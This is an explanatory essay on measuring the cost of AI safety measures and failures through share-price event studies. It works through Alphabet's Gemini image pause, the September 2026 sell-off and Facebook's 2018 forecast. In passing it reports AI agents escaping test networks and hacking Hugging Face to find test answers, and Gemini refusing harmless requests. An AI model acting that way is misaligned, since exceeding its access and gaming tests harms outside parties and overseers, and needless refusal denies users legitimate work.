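# Stock-market reactions to AI safety decisions and failures as a measure of cost

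## How event studies turn share prices into estimates of cost

When an AI company withdraws a feature, postpones a model or is publicly embarrassed by a chatbot, its share price often moves within hours. News reports tend to describe the move as billions of dollars of market value lost, and readers easily take that sum as the cost of the decision or mistake. Outsiders have few other measures of what caution costs an AI developer. How well this figure measures the cost depends on what a share price represents, how much of the move the news explains, and which piece of news explains it.

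Economists approach these questions with the event study, which estimates how a piece of news affected a firm's value from the movement in its share price around that time. In the standard survey, *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, MacKinlay (1997) traces the method to a 1933 paper by James Dolley on 95 stock splits. The share price rose after 57 of the splits and fell after 26. The method took roughly its present form in the late 1960s. Researchers have since applied it to mergers, regulation, product recalls and data breaches, and American courts rely heavily on it in securities fraud cases.

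### Prices as expected profits

A share is a claim on the money a company will earn for its owners. A dollar due in ten years is worth less than a dollar today, so investors discount it: for each year of waiting they divide by 1 + r, where r is the yearly return they demand for bearing that kind of risk. The value of the whole company to its shareholders is then

V = P₁/(1 + r) + P₂/(1 + r)² + P₃/(1 + r)³ + …

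where P₁ is the profit investors expect next year, P₂ the profit they expect the year after, and so on. (Strictly, P is the cash the company could hand to its owners, which differs somewhat from accounting profit.) If investors expect the same profit P every year for ever, the sum comes to P/r. An invented company with expected profits of $10 billion a year is worth $200 billion at a discount rate of 5 per cent.

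News can change V only by changing the expected profits or the discount rate. The textbook chapter *Event Studies* places this condition at the first step of the method. Suppose investors learn that the company will earn $9.5 billion a year instead of $10 billion. It is now worth $190 billion, and its shares should fall by 5 per cent as soon as buyers and sellers have absorbed the news, long before the lower profits appear in its accounts. The method is attractive because, as MacKinlay notes, direct measures of a firm's performance may need months or years of observation, whereas in a rational market the price reflects the whole effect at once.

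A share price responds only to the part of an announcement that investors did not expect. If investors see a 60 per cent chance of a product withdrawal that would cost the company $10 billion, the share price already reflects $6 billion of the loss, and the announcement lowers the company's market value by the remaining $4 billion.

The price is also only an estimate of present value, and such estimates can differ widely. When the rocket company SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026, the market valued it at more than $2 trillion, while the research firm Morningstar, using a discounted cash flow model of the kind described above, valued it at $780 billion, according to KNBA's *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (2026). An event study cannot settle which valuation is right. Fisch, Gelbach and Klick (2018), in *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation*, point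 out that the method can show that a price change was highly unusual, but not whether it was rational. The *Event Studies* chapter reviews work on company takeovers by Ben-David and colleagues (2026), who found no correlation between the share-price reaction to a deal and the value the deal later created.

### The market model

A raw price change mixes the news with whatever else moved the market that day. The AI developer Anthropic gained 17 per cent on its first day of trading in November 2026, while the Nasdaq and the S&P 500, two broad American share indices, both fell by more than 2 per cent, as Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reported. To isolate the effect of news, a researcher has to estimate what the share would have done without it. The usual tool is the market model, which takes the share's ordinary behaviour to be a straight-line function of the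 market's:

normal return = a + b × market return

Here a return is the percentage change in price over a day. The number a is the share's average daily drift when the market is flat, and b is its sensitivity to the market, so that a share with b = 1.2 typically falls 1.2 per cent when the market falls 1 per cent. The researcher finds a and b by fitting the line to an estimation window, an earlier period that shows how the share normally moves. MacKinlay suggests 120 trading days as an example and uses 250 in his own worked study. The window normally closes before the event, since otherwise the reaction itself would leak into the definition of normal. Three further steps lead to a dollar figure:

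abnormal return = actual return − normal return

cumulative abnormal return (CAR) = the sum of the abnormal returns over the event window

dollar change = abnormal return (or CAR) × market value before the event

The event window is the set of days over which the researcher measures the reaction. It should open when investors first learn the news. *Event study methods in corporate governance studies* (Ekkayokkaya and colleagues, 2023) advises keeping it as short as possible. It usually includes at least the day of the announcement and the day after, because companies often publish news after the exchange has closed. Each extra day captures more of a slow reaction, but also more of the effect of unrelated news.

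Take an invented developer worth $500 billion that suspends a product. From the estimation window, a = 0.02 per cent and b = 1.2.

| Day | Market return | Normal return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | −1.00% | 0.02 + 1.2 × (−1.00) = −1.18% | −4.20% | −3.02% |
| Next day | +0.50% | 0.02 + 1.2 × 0.50 = +0.62% | +0.30% | −0.32% |
| Both days (CAR) | | | | −3.34% |

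Headlines on the first evening would report a loss of $21 billion, which is 4.2 per cent of $500 billion. Under the market model, $5.9 billion of that is due to the general fall in share prices, which leaves an abnormal loss of $15.1 billion. Over both days, the abnormal loss is $16.7 billion.

Researchers use the ordinary t-test to judge whether a fall of this size is unusual for this share. They divide the abnormal return by its standard deviation, the typical size of the share's abnormal returns on days without special news. If those returns follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, 95 per cent of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero, and researchers by convention call anything beyond that statistically significant. Fisch, Gelbach and Klick give the example of a share with a standard deviation of 1.5 per cent, for which the threshold is 2.94 percentage points. With the same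 standard deviation, the invented developer's first-day result is t = −3.02/1.5 = −2.01, which is just significant. Over the two days together, the estimated loss is larger, but the standard deviation grows by a factor of the square root of two, to 2.12 per cent, so t = −3.34/2.12 = −1.57, which is not significant.

Even the statistically significant first-day estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent range that runs from a loss of about $0.4 billion to one of about $30 billion. An insignificant result does not prove that the news had no effect, because the test may have low statistical power, meaning little chance of detecting a real effect.

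Economists designed the method for studying many events together, and it performs far better that way. MacKinlay's study pools 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 companies of the Dow Jones index from 1989 to 1993. On the day of the announcement, the 189 pieces of good news brought an average abnormal return of 0.965 per cent, with a standard error (the standard deviation of the average) of 0.104, which gives a t of 9.28. The 238 pieces of bad news brought an average of −0.679 per cent, with a t of −6.93. Random movements cancel out in the average, so the study can clearly detect an effect of less than 1 per cent. An effect that small would be undetectable in the single invented firm above, and MacKinlay warns that tests on one event are unlikely to be useful.

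Newly listed companies have no price history from which to estimate a and b. The fallback is the market-adjusted model, which sets a to 0 and b to 1, so that the abnormal return is the share's return minus the market's. MacKinlay recommends this model only where nothing better is possible, since a volatile technology share may well have a b far from 1.

The other difficulty is choosing which market value to use in the dollar formula. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts Anthropic's value at its first close at $1.27 trillion on the shares outstanding and $1.75 trillion fully diluted, a count that includes shares the company is likely to issue later, such as those for employees. An abnormal return of 1 per cent is $12.7 billion on the first basis and $17.5 billion on the second.

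### Safety measures, safety failures and their costs

The events that concern AI safety are safety measures and safety failures. A safety measure is a developer's decision to withdraw, restrict or delay its AI, or to spend money, in order to reduce the harm its AI does. For example, CNA's *Explainer-What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026) reported that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, scrapped the release of its latest model in September 2026 amid security concerns. A safety failure occurs when an AI system does something harmful, false or unauthorised, or when someone shows that it does. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped their test networks and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models, while looking for the answers to a test. Measures and failures often occur together, because a failure is a common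 reason for taking a measure.

A measure can cost a company money in four ways, and the present-value formula shows how differently they weigh. Take again the company worth $200 billion on profits of $10 billion a year:

- One-off spending, say $1 billion to retrain a model, takes $1 billion off the value, or 0.5 per cent.
- Recurring spending of $1 billion a year, with no end in sight, takes off $1 billion/0.05 = $20 billion, or 10 per cent.
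- A delay of six months to a product that would add $2 billion a year costs about $1 billion, provided customers wait. If they move to a rival and stay there, it costs more.
- A limit on what the product may do depends on how long it lasts. One that removes 5 per cent of profits for good costs $10 billion, while the same limit for a single month costs about $42 million, or 0.02 per cent.

Investors seldom know these inputs well. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reported that Anthropic's draft prospectus called its safety work "resource-intensive" but put no figure on it. The company had separately disclosed that about 6 per cent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in one sample week in July 2026. The cost of delay is even harder to estimate in advance. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record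 IPO* reported that on the day of the listing the chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace the training and deployment of Anthropic's systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of their safety. The pledge has no end date, so investors have no length of delay to put into the formula.

### Whose costs, and which companies

A share price reflects only the costs that fall on shareholders. If a chatbot's false advice injures a user, the price falls only to the extent that investors expect lawsuits, fines or lost customers. Likewise, a delay that protects the public helps the share price only if it also spares the company some loss. In the most extreme case, the price doesn't reflect the harm at all. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, remarks that if Anthropic's technology killed everyone, its stock and its bonds would perform identically, so an investor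 choosing between them can ignore the possibility. A safety measure can therefore lower the share price even if it does more good than harm overall, and even if it serves the company's declared purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which requires its directors to weigh a public mission against profit, and it warned investors that its board may not resolve conflicts in their favour.

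The method also needs a share that trades every day. As of December 2026, five American developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, are publicly traded. Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta and Microsoft have been listed for many years. SpaceX, which acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI earlier in 2026, listed on 12 June. Anthropic listed on 19 November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The Chinese model developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI unicorns go public* (2026).

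Of the five, only Anthropic is purely an AI company. SpaceX's value comes mostly from rockets and satellites, and the other three rely on advertising, software and cloud services, so news about one AI product moves these four companies' share prices much less than it would move a pure AI company's. But because the companies are so large, even a small percentage move can produce a large dollar figure in headlines. Gulf News put Microsoft's value at $3.8 trillion, so a 1 per cent move would be $38 billion.

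OpenAI has no listed shares, so its valuation comes from funding rounds. Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO* (2026) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the listing in September 2026 until the company could make "confident safety decisions". By December it was aiming for the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) put the current target valuation at $1.25 trillion, down from at least $1.4 trillion in September, but nobody can attribute a change over two months to one piece of news. Daily reactions to events at OpenAI can be seen only indirectly, in the share prices of its backers. The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026) reported that shares in the Japanese investor SoftBank fell 13 per cent in a day in June 2026 on an earlier report that the listing might be delayed.

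When a listed developer's shares fall after it has a safety failure and responds with a safety measure, there are three possible explanations. The fall may reflect the cost of the safety measure, because investors expect less profit from a product that the company has withdrawn, restricted or delayed. It may reflect the cost of the failure, because investors have learned something bad about the product or its makers and would have sold whatever the company did next. Or it may be noise, a movement that ordinary variation or confounding news (other news in the event window) would have caused anyway.

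## Alphabet's share price after the Gemini image pause of February 2024

The best-known fall of this kind is Alphabet's. In February 2024 Google's chatbot Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures of people, and Google paused the feature within a day. Two trading days after the pause, Alphabet's shares fell by 4.4 per cent, reducing its market value by about $80 billion.

### From the complaints to the return of the feature

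At the start of February 2024, Google added image generation, including images of people, to Gemini, its chatbot until then called Bard. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, dates the wave of complaints to Wednesday 21 February, when social media users began posting Gemini's pictures of the American Founding Fathers as people of colour. Others reported that it would not draw white people at all. Elon Musk called the tool racist. On Thursday morning Google announced that it would stop generating images of people for the time being and release an improved version soon. The rest of the chatbot stayed available.

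On Friday 23 February, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to avoid known faults of image generators and to return a range of people when a user asked for, say, someone walking a dog. But the tuning did not account for requests where a range was plainly out of place, such as those for a particular historical setting. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests because it wrongly classed them as sensitive. The failure therefore came partly from an earlier safety measure, which makes it harder to attribute any later loss to a particular decision. Raghavan added that Gemini was separate from Google's search engine, and promised extensive testing before images of people came back.

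The complaints then spread from pictures to text. Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (2024) reports that users found Gemini equating Musk's influence on society with Adolf Hitler's. Alphabet's shares fell on Monday 26 February. The same day, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told a conference in Barcelona that Google hoped to restore the image feature within a couple of weeks.

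Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, wrote to employees on Tuesday evening, after the stock exchange closed. He called the responses "completely unacceptable" and promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail. Google began to bring back images of people at the end of August 2024, six months after the pause began, and at first only for paying subscribers. Investors who traded on that Monday did not know the pause would last so long.

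### The prices day by day

Alphabet has two listed classes of share, class A (GOOGL), which carries a vote, and class C (GOOG), which does not. They trade at nearly the same price. The class A closes below come from MarketBeat (2024). The class C prices are approximate figures from Options Analysis Suite's *GOOG Options History* (2024), except for Monday's, which is the official close that Enos (2024) reported in *Alphabet Inc (NASDAQ:$GOOG) Slides As AI Controversies Trigger Sell-Off*. The index levels come from MarketBeat's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday, 2/21/2024* (2024) and from the summaries Quartz carried under the same title for the next six trading days.

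| February 2024 | Class A | Class C (approx.) | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wed 21 | $142.55 | $143.66 | 4,981.80 | 15,580.87 |
| Thu 22 | $144.09 | $145.31 | 5,087.03 | 16,041.62 |
| Fri 23 | $143.96 | $145.28 | 5,088.80 | 15,996.82 |
| Mon 26 | $137.57 | $138.75 | 5,069.53 | 15,976.25 |
| Tue 27 | $138.88 | $140.13 | 5,078.18 | 16,035.30 |
| Wed 28 | $136.38 | $137.28 | 5,069.76 | 15,947.74 |
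| Thu 29 | $138.46 | $138.64 | 5,096.27 | 16,091.92 |

The next table shows abnormal returns calculated from these closes with the market-adjusted model, which subtracts the index's return from the share's. Alphabet has a long enough price history for the full market model, but readers can check every figure from the simpler model by hand, and the market moved so little on most of these days that the choice of model makes little difference.

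| February 2024 | Class A return | S&P 500 return | Nasdaq return | Abnormal return against S&P 500 | Abnormal return against Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thu 22 (pause) | +1.08% | +2.11% | +2.96% | −1.03% | −1.88% |
| Fri 23 | −0.09% | +0.03% | −0.28% | −0.12% | +0.19% |
| Mon 26 | −4.44% | −0.38% | −0.13% | −4.06% | −4.31% |
| Tue 27 | +0.95% | +0.17% | +0.37% | +0.78% | +0.58% |
| Wed 28 | −1.80% | −0.17% | −0.55% | −1.63% | −1.25% |
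| Thu 29 | +1.53% | +0.52% | +0.90% | +1.01% | +0.63% |
| All six days (CAR) | | | | −5.05% | −6.04% |

Alphabet's shares rose on Thursday, the day of the pause. They had also risen on Wednesday, as the complaints were spreading, when class C gained about 1 per cent while the Nasdaq fell 0.3 per cent. Thursday's abnormal return is negative only because the market rose more than Alphabet did. Nvidia, a chipmaker that makes up a large part of both indices, had published very strong results, and Quartz reported that its shares gained more than 16 per cent. Some of Alphabet's apparent shortfall therefore reflects Nvidia's gain.

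Thursday is also the only day when the choice of model makes a noticeable difference. If Alphabet's sensitivity to the S&P 500 were 1.2 instead of 1, its abnormal return would change from −1.03 to −1.45 per cent on Thursday, but only from −4.06 to −3.98 per cent on Monday.

Monday accounts for nearly four-fifths of Alphabet's abnormal loss from Thursday to Monday measured against the S&P 500, and a little over 70 per cent measured against the Nasdaq. By then investors had known of the pause for almost two full trading sessions. The usual two-day window would have ended on Friday evening with a cumulative abnormal return of −1.15 per cent against the S&P 500, a loss of about $20 billion, and would have missed Monday's fall, which made the headlines.

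The delay may have occurred because investors needed the weekend to decide that the episode mattered. They may instead have reacted on Monday to something newer than the pause, such as the text answers or analysts' warnings, or sold for other reasons.

Option prices also show how traders reacted over these days. An option is a right to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. It costs more when traders expect larger swings in the share price, so option prices imply a forecast of volatility. For Alphabet's class C shares, Options Analysis Suite shows that forecast rising from 22.0 per cent on Friday to 25.1 per cent on Monday, the sharpest one-day increase of the month. Traders had become less certain about Alphabet's near future as well as less willing to pay for its shares. Monday's figure was still in the bottom third of its range over the previous year, and by Thursday's close it had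 fallen to 23.5 per cent.

### Why the reported losses differ

Within three days, the press had published different figures for Alphabet's loss: more than $70 billion, $90 billion and $96.9 billion. These can be checked using the number of shares. In its *Form 10-K* for 2023, Alphabet reported 5,893 million class A shares, 5,671 million class C shares and 869 million class B shares, which have extra votes and are not listed. With class B valued at the class A price, Alphabet was worth about $1.797 trillion at Friday's close. Class A fell by $6.39 on Monday and class C by about $6.53, a total loss of $80 billion. Applying the 4.44 per cent fall to $1.797 trillion gives a matching $79.8 billion.

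The figure of more than $70 billion dates from Monday's trading session. BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google’s AI offerings* reported it with a fall of as much as 4.4 per cent, and Fox Business' *Google parent company value plummets losing $70 billion after Gemini AI scandal* repeated both figures from MarketWatch. A 4.4 per cent fall is $79 billion, so the reported figure was correct but imprecise, possibly because some data services count only listed shares. Without the unlisted class B shares, Monday's loss is about $75 billion.

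Forbes put the loss at $90 billion, which does not match the reported fall in the share price. Nairametrics, which relayed the Forbes report, gives a fall of 4.5 per cent to $138.75, the class C close. On a market value of $1.8 trillion, that is a loss of $81 billion. A one-day loss of $90 billion would have required a fall of 5 per cent or a market value of $2 trillion. BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet faces 'clear and present danger' of falling short in AI* (2024) later put the day's loss at $80 billion.

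The largest figure, $96 billion, covers a longer window. Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* reported, citing Dow Jones data, that Alphabet's market value had fallen by 5.4 per cent since the pause, from $1.798 trillion to $1.702 trillion, while the S&P 500 had lost 0.3 per cent and the Nasdaq 0.6 per cent. These figures match a window from the close on Thursday 22 February to the close on Wednesday 28 February, which includes Monday's fall, Tuesday's partial recovery and a further drop on Wednesday. The window leaves out the day of the pause because it opens at Thursday's close, hours after Google's announcement.

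The table below applies different windows to the same prices.

| Trading days counted | Change in class A | Change in market value | CAR against S&P 500 | CAR in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thu 22 (day of the pause) | +1.08% | +$19bn | −1.03% | −$18bn |
| Thu 22 and Fri 23 | +0.99% | +$18bn | −1.15% | −$20bn |
| Mon 26 | −4.44% | −$80bn | −4.06% | −$73bn |
| Fri 23 to Wed 28 (Dow Jones) | −5.35% | −$96bn | −5.03% | −$90bn |
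| Thu 22 to Wed 28 | −4.33% | −$77bn | −6.06% | −$108bn |
| Thu 22 to Thu 29 | −2.87% | −$51bn | −5.05% | −$90bn |

Adding the day of the pause to the Dow Jones window lowers the headline loss from $96 billion to $77 billion, because Alphabet's shares rose that day. It also raises the abnormal loss from $90 billion to $108 billion, because the market rose more than they did. Extending the window by a day, to 29 February, then cuts the headline loss to $51 billion. These choices are all reasonable enough that a writer could defend either a large or a small figure.

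### What analysts said, and what else was in the news

The most widely quoted explanation on the Monday came from Ben Reitzes, an analyst at Melius Research. In a note to clients that BNN Bloomberg quoted, Reitzes warned that the problems might feed a perception of Google as "an unreliable source for AI" and so create an opening for competitors. He was mainly concerned with search. Melius expected AI features to change how people look things up, which would give rivals an opportunity in any case, and a larger one if a meaningful share of users came to worry about false or biased answers from Google. On this account, Alphabet risked losing some of its search business, which is worth far more than an image generator.

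Bloomberg similarly wrote that investors feared Google's missteps in AI were putting search at risk. At the end of the week, BNN Bloomberg wrote that Alphabet's investors cared only about whether it could get AI right. Nairametrics mentioned Microsoft's strength as a competitor and noted that Alphabet had lost more than $100 billion in market value in February 2023, after its chatbot made factual errors at its announcement. Semafor's commentary treated the faults as less serious. It described them as a fixable mistake in the product's fine-tuning and guardrails, not in the underlying models, and as a sign of how fast Google was now moving, but acknowledged that the damage to Google's reputation might be harder to repair.

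Analysts' explanations of the fall record what professional investors were discussing, but they are weak evidence of what caused it. An analyst who writes on the day of a fall is expected to explain it, and Gemini was the obvious subject. A pessimistic note can also move the price itself. News outlets tied the same fall to different events. BNN Bloomberg and Fox Business described it as coming after the pause, which could lead readers to blame the pause. Nairametrics wrote of a series of problems with Gemini, which suggests that the failure was to blame.

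Other news about Alphabet at the time was mostly mild or favourable. On 22 February, the day of the pause, CBS News (2024) reported a $60 million deal that let Google train its AI on posts from the discussion site Reddit. Google had also released new models in the preceding weeks, and Pichai said in his memo that two of them had been well received: a model that could take in about a million tokens (word fragments) at once, and a set of open models. On Monday itself, Hassabis promised that the feature would return soon, which should, if anything, have helped the shares.

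None of these items seems to explain a fall of 4 per cent, and neither does the wider market's performance that Monday. According to Nairametrics, Alphabet had the largest percentage fall that day among S&P 500 companies worth more than $50 billion. The lack of another explanation in the news does not prove that Gemini caused the fall, since large shareholders also sell for reasons they never announce. Gemini's role in Wednesday's further drop is even less certain. Pichai's memo had become public the night before, but Quartz reported that big technology shares were falling in general.

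### The recovery

Alphabet's shares kept falling for another week. The Class A shares had their lowest close of 2024 on 6 March, at $131.40, 8.7 per cent below the close on the Friday before the fall. According to MarketBeat, they had recovered to $147.68 by 18 March, three weeks after the fall, and were above that Friday's close. They ended the year at $189.30. Convex Trade's *Alphabet (GOOGL) in 2024* puts the gain for the year at 37 per cent, measured from the first price of January. Macrotrends' *Alphabet* (2025) puts it at 36 per cent, measured from the last close of 2023 and adjusted for dividends.

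Alphabet's later share prices do not show that investors overreacted in February or that the episode cost the company nothing, because those prices also reflect everything that happened afterwards. YCharts' *Alphabet Inc (GOOG)* (2024) recorded a 12.2 per cent jump in class C shares after the exchange closed on 25 April. CBS News noted that Alphabet had just reported another quarter of strong growth and announced its first quarterly dividend. On a market value of $1.95 trillion, the jump was worth about $238 billion, three times the loss of 26 February, and it was unrelated to the image pause. The general rise in share prices also helped, as the S&P 500 gained about 23 per cent over the year.

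Alphabet's shares could have a good year even if the Gemini episode caused a lasting loss. If the episode permanently lowered the company's value by 4.44 per cent, the shares would have ended the year at about $198 without it, instead of $189, a gain of 43 per cent instead of 37. The annual figure would not show this loss, because nobody can observe what the gain would have been without the episode.

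The fall may also have been a reasonable response to a risk that later receded. If investors on 26 February saw a new 10 per cent chance that Google would lose its lead in search, and thought this loss would cut the company's value by 44 per cent, they were right to pay 4.4 per cent less for the shares. The price would then recover as the risk receded, but the recovery would not show that the fall had been a mistake. Likewise, the low of 6 March does not show that the reaction on 26 February was too small.

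A quick reversal without fresh news would be better evidence of an overreaction, but there was none in the first few days. Alphabet's abnormal returns against the S&P 500 on the three days after the fall were +0.78, −1.63 and +1.01 per cent, which add up to +0.16 per cent. Against the Nasdaq, they add up to −0.04 per cent. By 29 February, the shares had recovered almost none of Monday's abnormal loss.

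## The case that price falls measure what safety measures cost

Some of the press treated Alphabet's loss as the result of its decision to pause Gemini features. Fox Business wrote that the company had "taken a beating" since "pulling the plug" on them, and it counted $96.9 billion in lost value since Google "hit pause". A serious economic argument supports treating the loss as the cost of that decision.

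### The capitalisation argument

A safety measure lowers or delays a developer's profits. A withdrawn product earns nothing, a restricted one attracts fewer customers, and a delayed one starts earning later. Investors have their own money at stake, so they work out the lost profits as soon as they hear of the measure and pay less for the shares. If no other news moves the share price in the event window, the abnormal fall in market value equals the present value of those lost profits.

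As with the invented companies above, a measure that reduces profit by the same amount every year for ever lowers the company's value by the yearly loss divided by r. If a measure leaves profits intact but makes all of them arrive t years late, the company loses a fraction of its value:

fraction lost = 1 − 1/(1 + r)ᵗ

At a discount rate of 8 per cent, delaying all of a company's profits by one year lowers its value by 7.4 per cent, and delaying them by six months lowers it by 3.8 per cent. A company that delays one product among many loses far less, because only that product's profits arrive late.

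The argument appeals to people outside the company, who can see its share price but not its internal forecasts. The fall in price also reflects any benefits of caution that reach shareholders. If a measure spares the company some lawsuits, investors subtract that saving from the loss, so the fall in value is smaller than the revenue the company has given up.

### The sell-off of 14 September 2026

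The best-known example of investors reasoning this way came after Gemini. On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on the whole industry to slow the development of more powerful models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX endorsed the argument. AI shares fell around the world the following Monday.

In Business Standard's *Global markets fall sharply as AI slowdown worries hit chipmakers* (2026), Matt Maley of the brokerage Miller Tabak made the capitalisation argument that if the promised returns from AI come later, it makes sense for investors to be less enthusiastic. In etnet's *【ＡＩ】全球AI核心決策層認同AI需放緩，日韓科技股齊暴跌* (2026), Wataru Akiyama, a strategist at the Japanese broker Nomura, applied the argument to chipmakers and companies that build AI infrastructure, arguing that worries about AI safety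 had worsened their profit outlook.

The table below lists the day's price changes. The figures for the three American chipmakers come from the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, SoftBank's from Mint's *SoftBank share price tumbles 14%*, and the index figures from RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026). Those for the four large technology companies come from Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026), in Fortune, and are prices from Monday morning, not closing prices.

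| Share or index | Connection with AI development | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Large shareholder in OpenAI | −10.7% |
| Intel | Chipmaker | −6% |
| AMD | Chipmaker | −4% |
| Nvidia | Chipmaker | −3% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | Chip companies | −5.9% |
| Amazon | Runs data centres | −1.6% (morning) |
| Meta | Develops models, runs data centres | +1.4% (morning) |
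| Microsoft | Develops models, runs data centres | +1.6% (morning) |
| Alphabet | Develops models, runs data centres | about +2% (morning) |
| Dow Jones US Software Index | Software companies | +3.3% |
| S&P 500 | Whole market | −0.5% |

The chip index lost 5.4 per cent relative to the market. The delay formula gives the same loss if all of chip companies' future profits arrive nearly nine months late, which is not an absurd response to a call for the whole industry to slow down.

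Other news also weighed on shares that day. Brent crude oil rose above $108 a barrel that morning after Saudi Arabia closed a pipeline, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reported that market prices implied an 88 per cent chance of an interest-rate rise that week. RTTNews thought that the market as a whole had mostly followed the price of oil. But high oil prices and interest rates hurt most companies, so they cannot easily explain why software shares rose by 3.3 per cent while chip shares fell by 5.9 per cent. A slowdown in frontier AI would hurt chip sellers and might help software companies. The analyst Dan Ives argued that day that software companies and other model developers could use the extra time to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap between software and chip shares is fairly good evidence that investors were pricing in some chance of a slowdown.

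SoftBank's fall is harder to attribute to the essay. Altman had said the same weekend that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, and SoftBank owns about 13 per cent of OpenAI, according to The Tribune's *Global AI stocks slide as tech leaders call for a slower development* (2026). SoftBank's shares had already lost 13 per cent in a day in June, when nobody was calling for a slowdown, after a report that the listing might be delayed. Altman did give safety as a reason for the September postponement, so some of the loss may still be a cost of caution, but from the postponement rather than the call for a slowdown. SoftBank also borrows heavily, including $10 billion against its OpenAI stake. Debt magnifies share price movements, because lenders are owed the same sum whatever happens to the assets. If a company owns assets worth $100 billion and owes $40 billion, a 6 per cent fall in the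 assets wipes out 10 per cent of the shareholders' stake.

Several analysts doubted there would be much of a slowdown for investors to price in. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis told the Los Angeles Times that there would be no "material slowdown", since the companies could keep selling their current models during a pause in training. Justin Post and Nitin Bansal at Bank of America expected demand for AI capacity to stay strong for years. Max Kettner of HSBC called the fears "overblown" and thought a slower build-out could eventually make AI companies more profitable. Gil Luria of the investment bank D.A. Davidson told Fortune that no laboratories had announced a halt to training, and that until they did, "they're not actually slowing down".

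According to *KI-Aktien wie Micron, NVIDIA, AMD und Co. erholen sich*, KC Rajkumar of Lynx Equity Strategies looked for signs of a slowdown among suppliers and found no cancelled orders for memory chips and no slower deliveries of AI processors. Rajkumar also noted that the essay contained no call for fewer data centres. Rajkumar blamed the fall on bond yields and geopolitical tension, but that explanation fits poorly with the rise in software shares. On Tuesday AMD shares recovered as much as half of Monday's loss, and Nvidia and Intel shares recovered about a fifth of theirs.

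Despite these doubts, investors may still have been right to sell, because a share price can reasonably fall on a mere possibility. The chip index's 5.4 per cent fall is equally consistent with an even chance of losing 11 per cent of future profits and a one-in-ten chance of losing more than half of them. So even if the essay caused the whole fall, it does not show how much a slowdown would cost chipmakers if one happened.

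A more basic difficulty is that most of the companies whose shares fell were not the ones proposing to slow down. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell equipment to AI developers. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* quoted Adam Crisafulli of the research firm Vital Knowledge, who said that such "pick and shovel" suppliers were suffering most. Anthropic and OpenAI had no listed shares at the time. Among listed developers, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose that morning, although Microsoft had just published a safety code for its own models. At least for Alphabet and Meta, the gains seem to have lasted, since the S&P 500 sector that includes both, communication services, closed 2.79 per cent higher.

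Luria's explanation was that these companies could gain from a slowdown. While AI improves quickly, they have to keep building data centres to meet demand. If progress slows, they can stop building and collect the returns on what they already own, much as Amazon's cash flow surged when it cut back on new warehouses after the pandemic. On this account, Alphabet and Microsoft keep some of the money that Nvidia loses. Adding up the suppliers' losses to measure the cost of AI safety therefore counts their lost sales but leaves out their customers' savings.

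### Facebook and Roblox

Amodei's essay contained no forecast of sales or profits. The capitalisation argument is stronger when a company gives investors figures for how much it expects to earn after adopting a measure. Two internet companies whose main business was not AI did so, and the shares of each fell by about 19 per cent within a day.

On Facebook's *Second Quarter 2018 Results Conference Call* (2018), held on 25 July, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that the company, now Meta, was spending so much on security that it would "significantly impact our profitability". The finance chief, David Wehner, expected revenue growth to slow by high single-digit percentage points in each of the next two quarters, and the operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, to fall from 44 per cent to the mid-30s over several years. The fall in Facebook's shares that followed was the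 largest one-day loss of market value by any American company up to that time. Forrester's *Facebook’s Latest Earnings Report Should Not Alter Marketers’ View* (2018) attributed it to the margin forecast.

The size of the fall fits the forecast well. A company whose margin drops from 44 to 35 per cent earns about a fifth less on the same revenue, and if that lasts, its value should fall by about a fifth. Facebook's investors may well have lowered the share price to reflect the profit they expected the company to lose, as the argument describes.

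It is much less clear how much of that loss was due to safety. Wehner listed safety and security among the causes of rising costs, along with product development, infrastructure, virtual reality, marketing and buying content, but gave no separate amount for any of them. Slower revenue growth had other causes. Currency movements had turned against the company, and Facebook was promoting Stories, which earned less from advertising. It was also giving users more choice over their data, which is closer to a safety measure. If safety and security accounted for a quarter of the fall in the margin, they would explain about 5 of the 19 percentage points, but a quarter is a guess, because nothing in the call supports any particular fraction.

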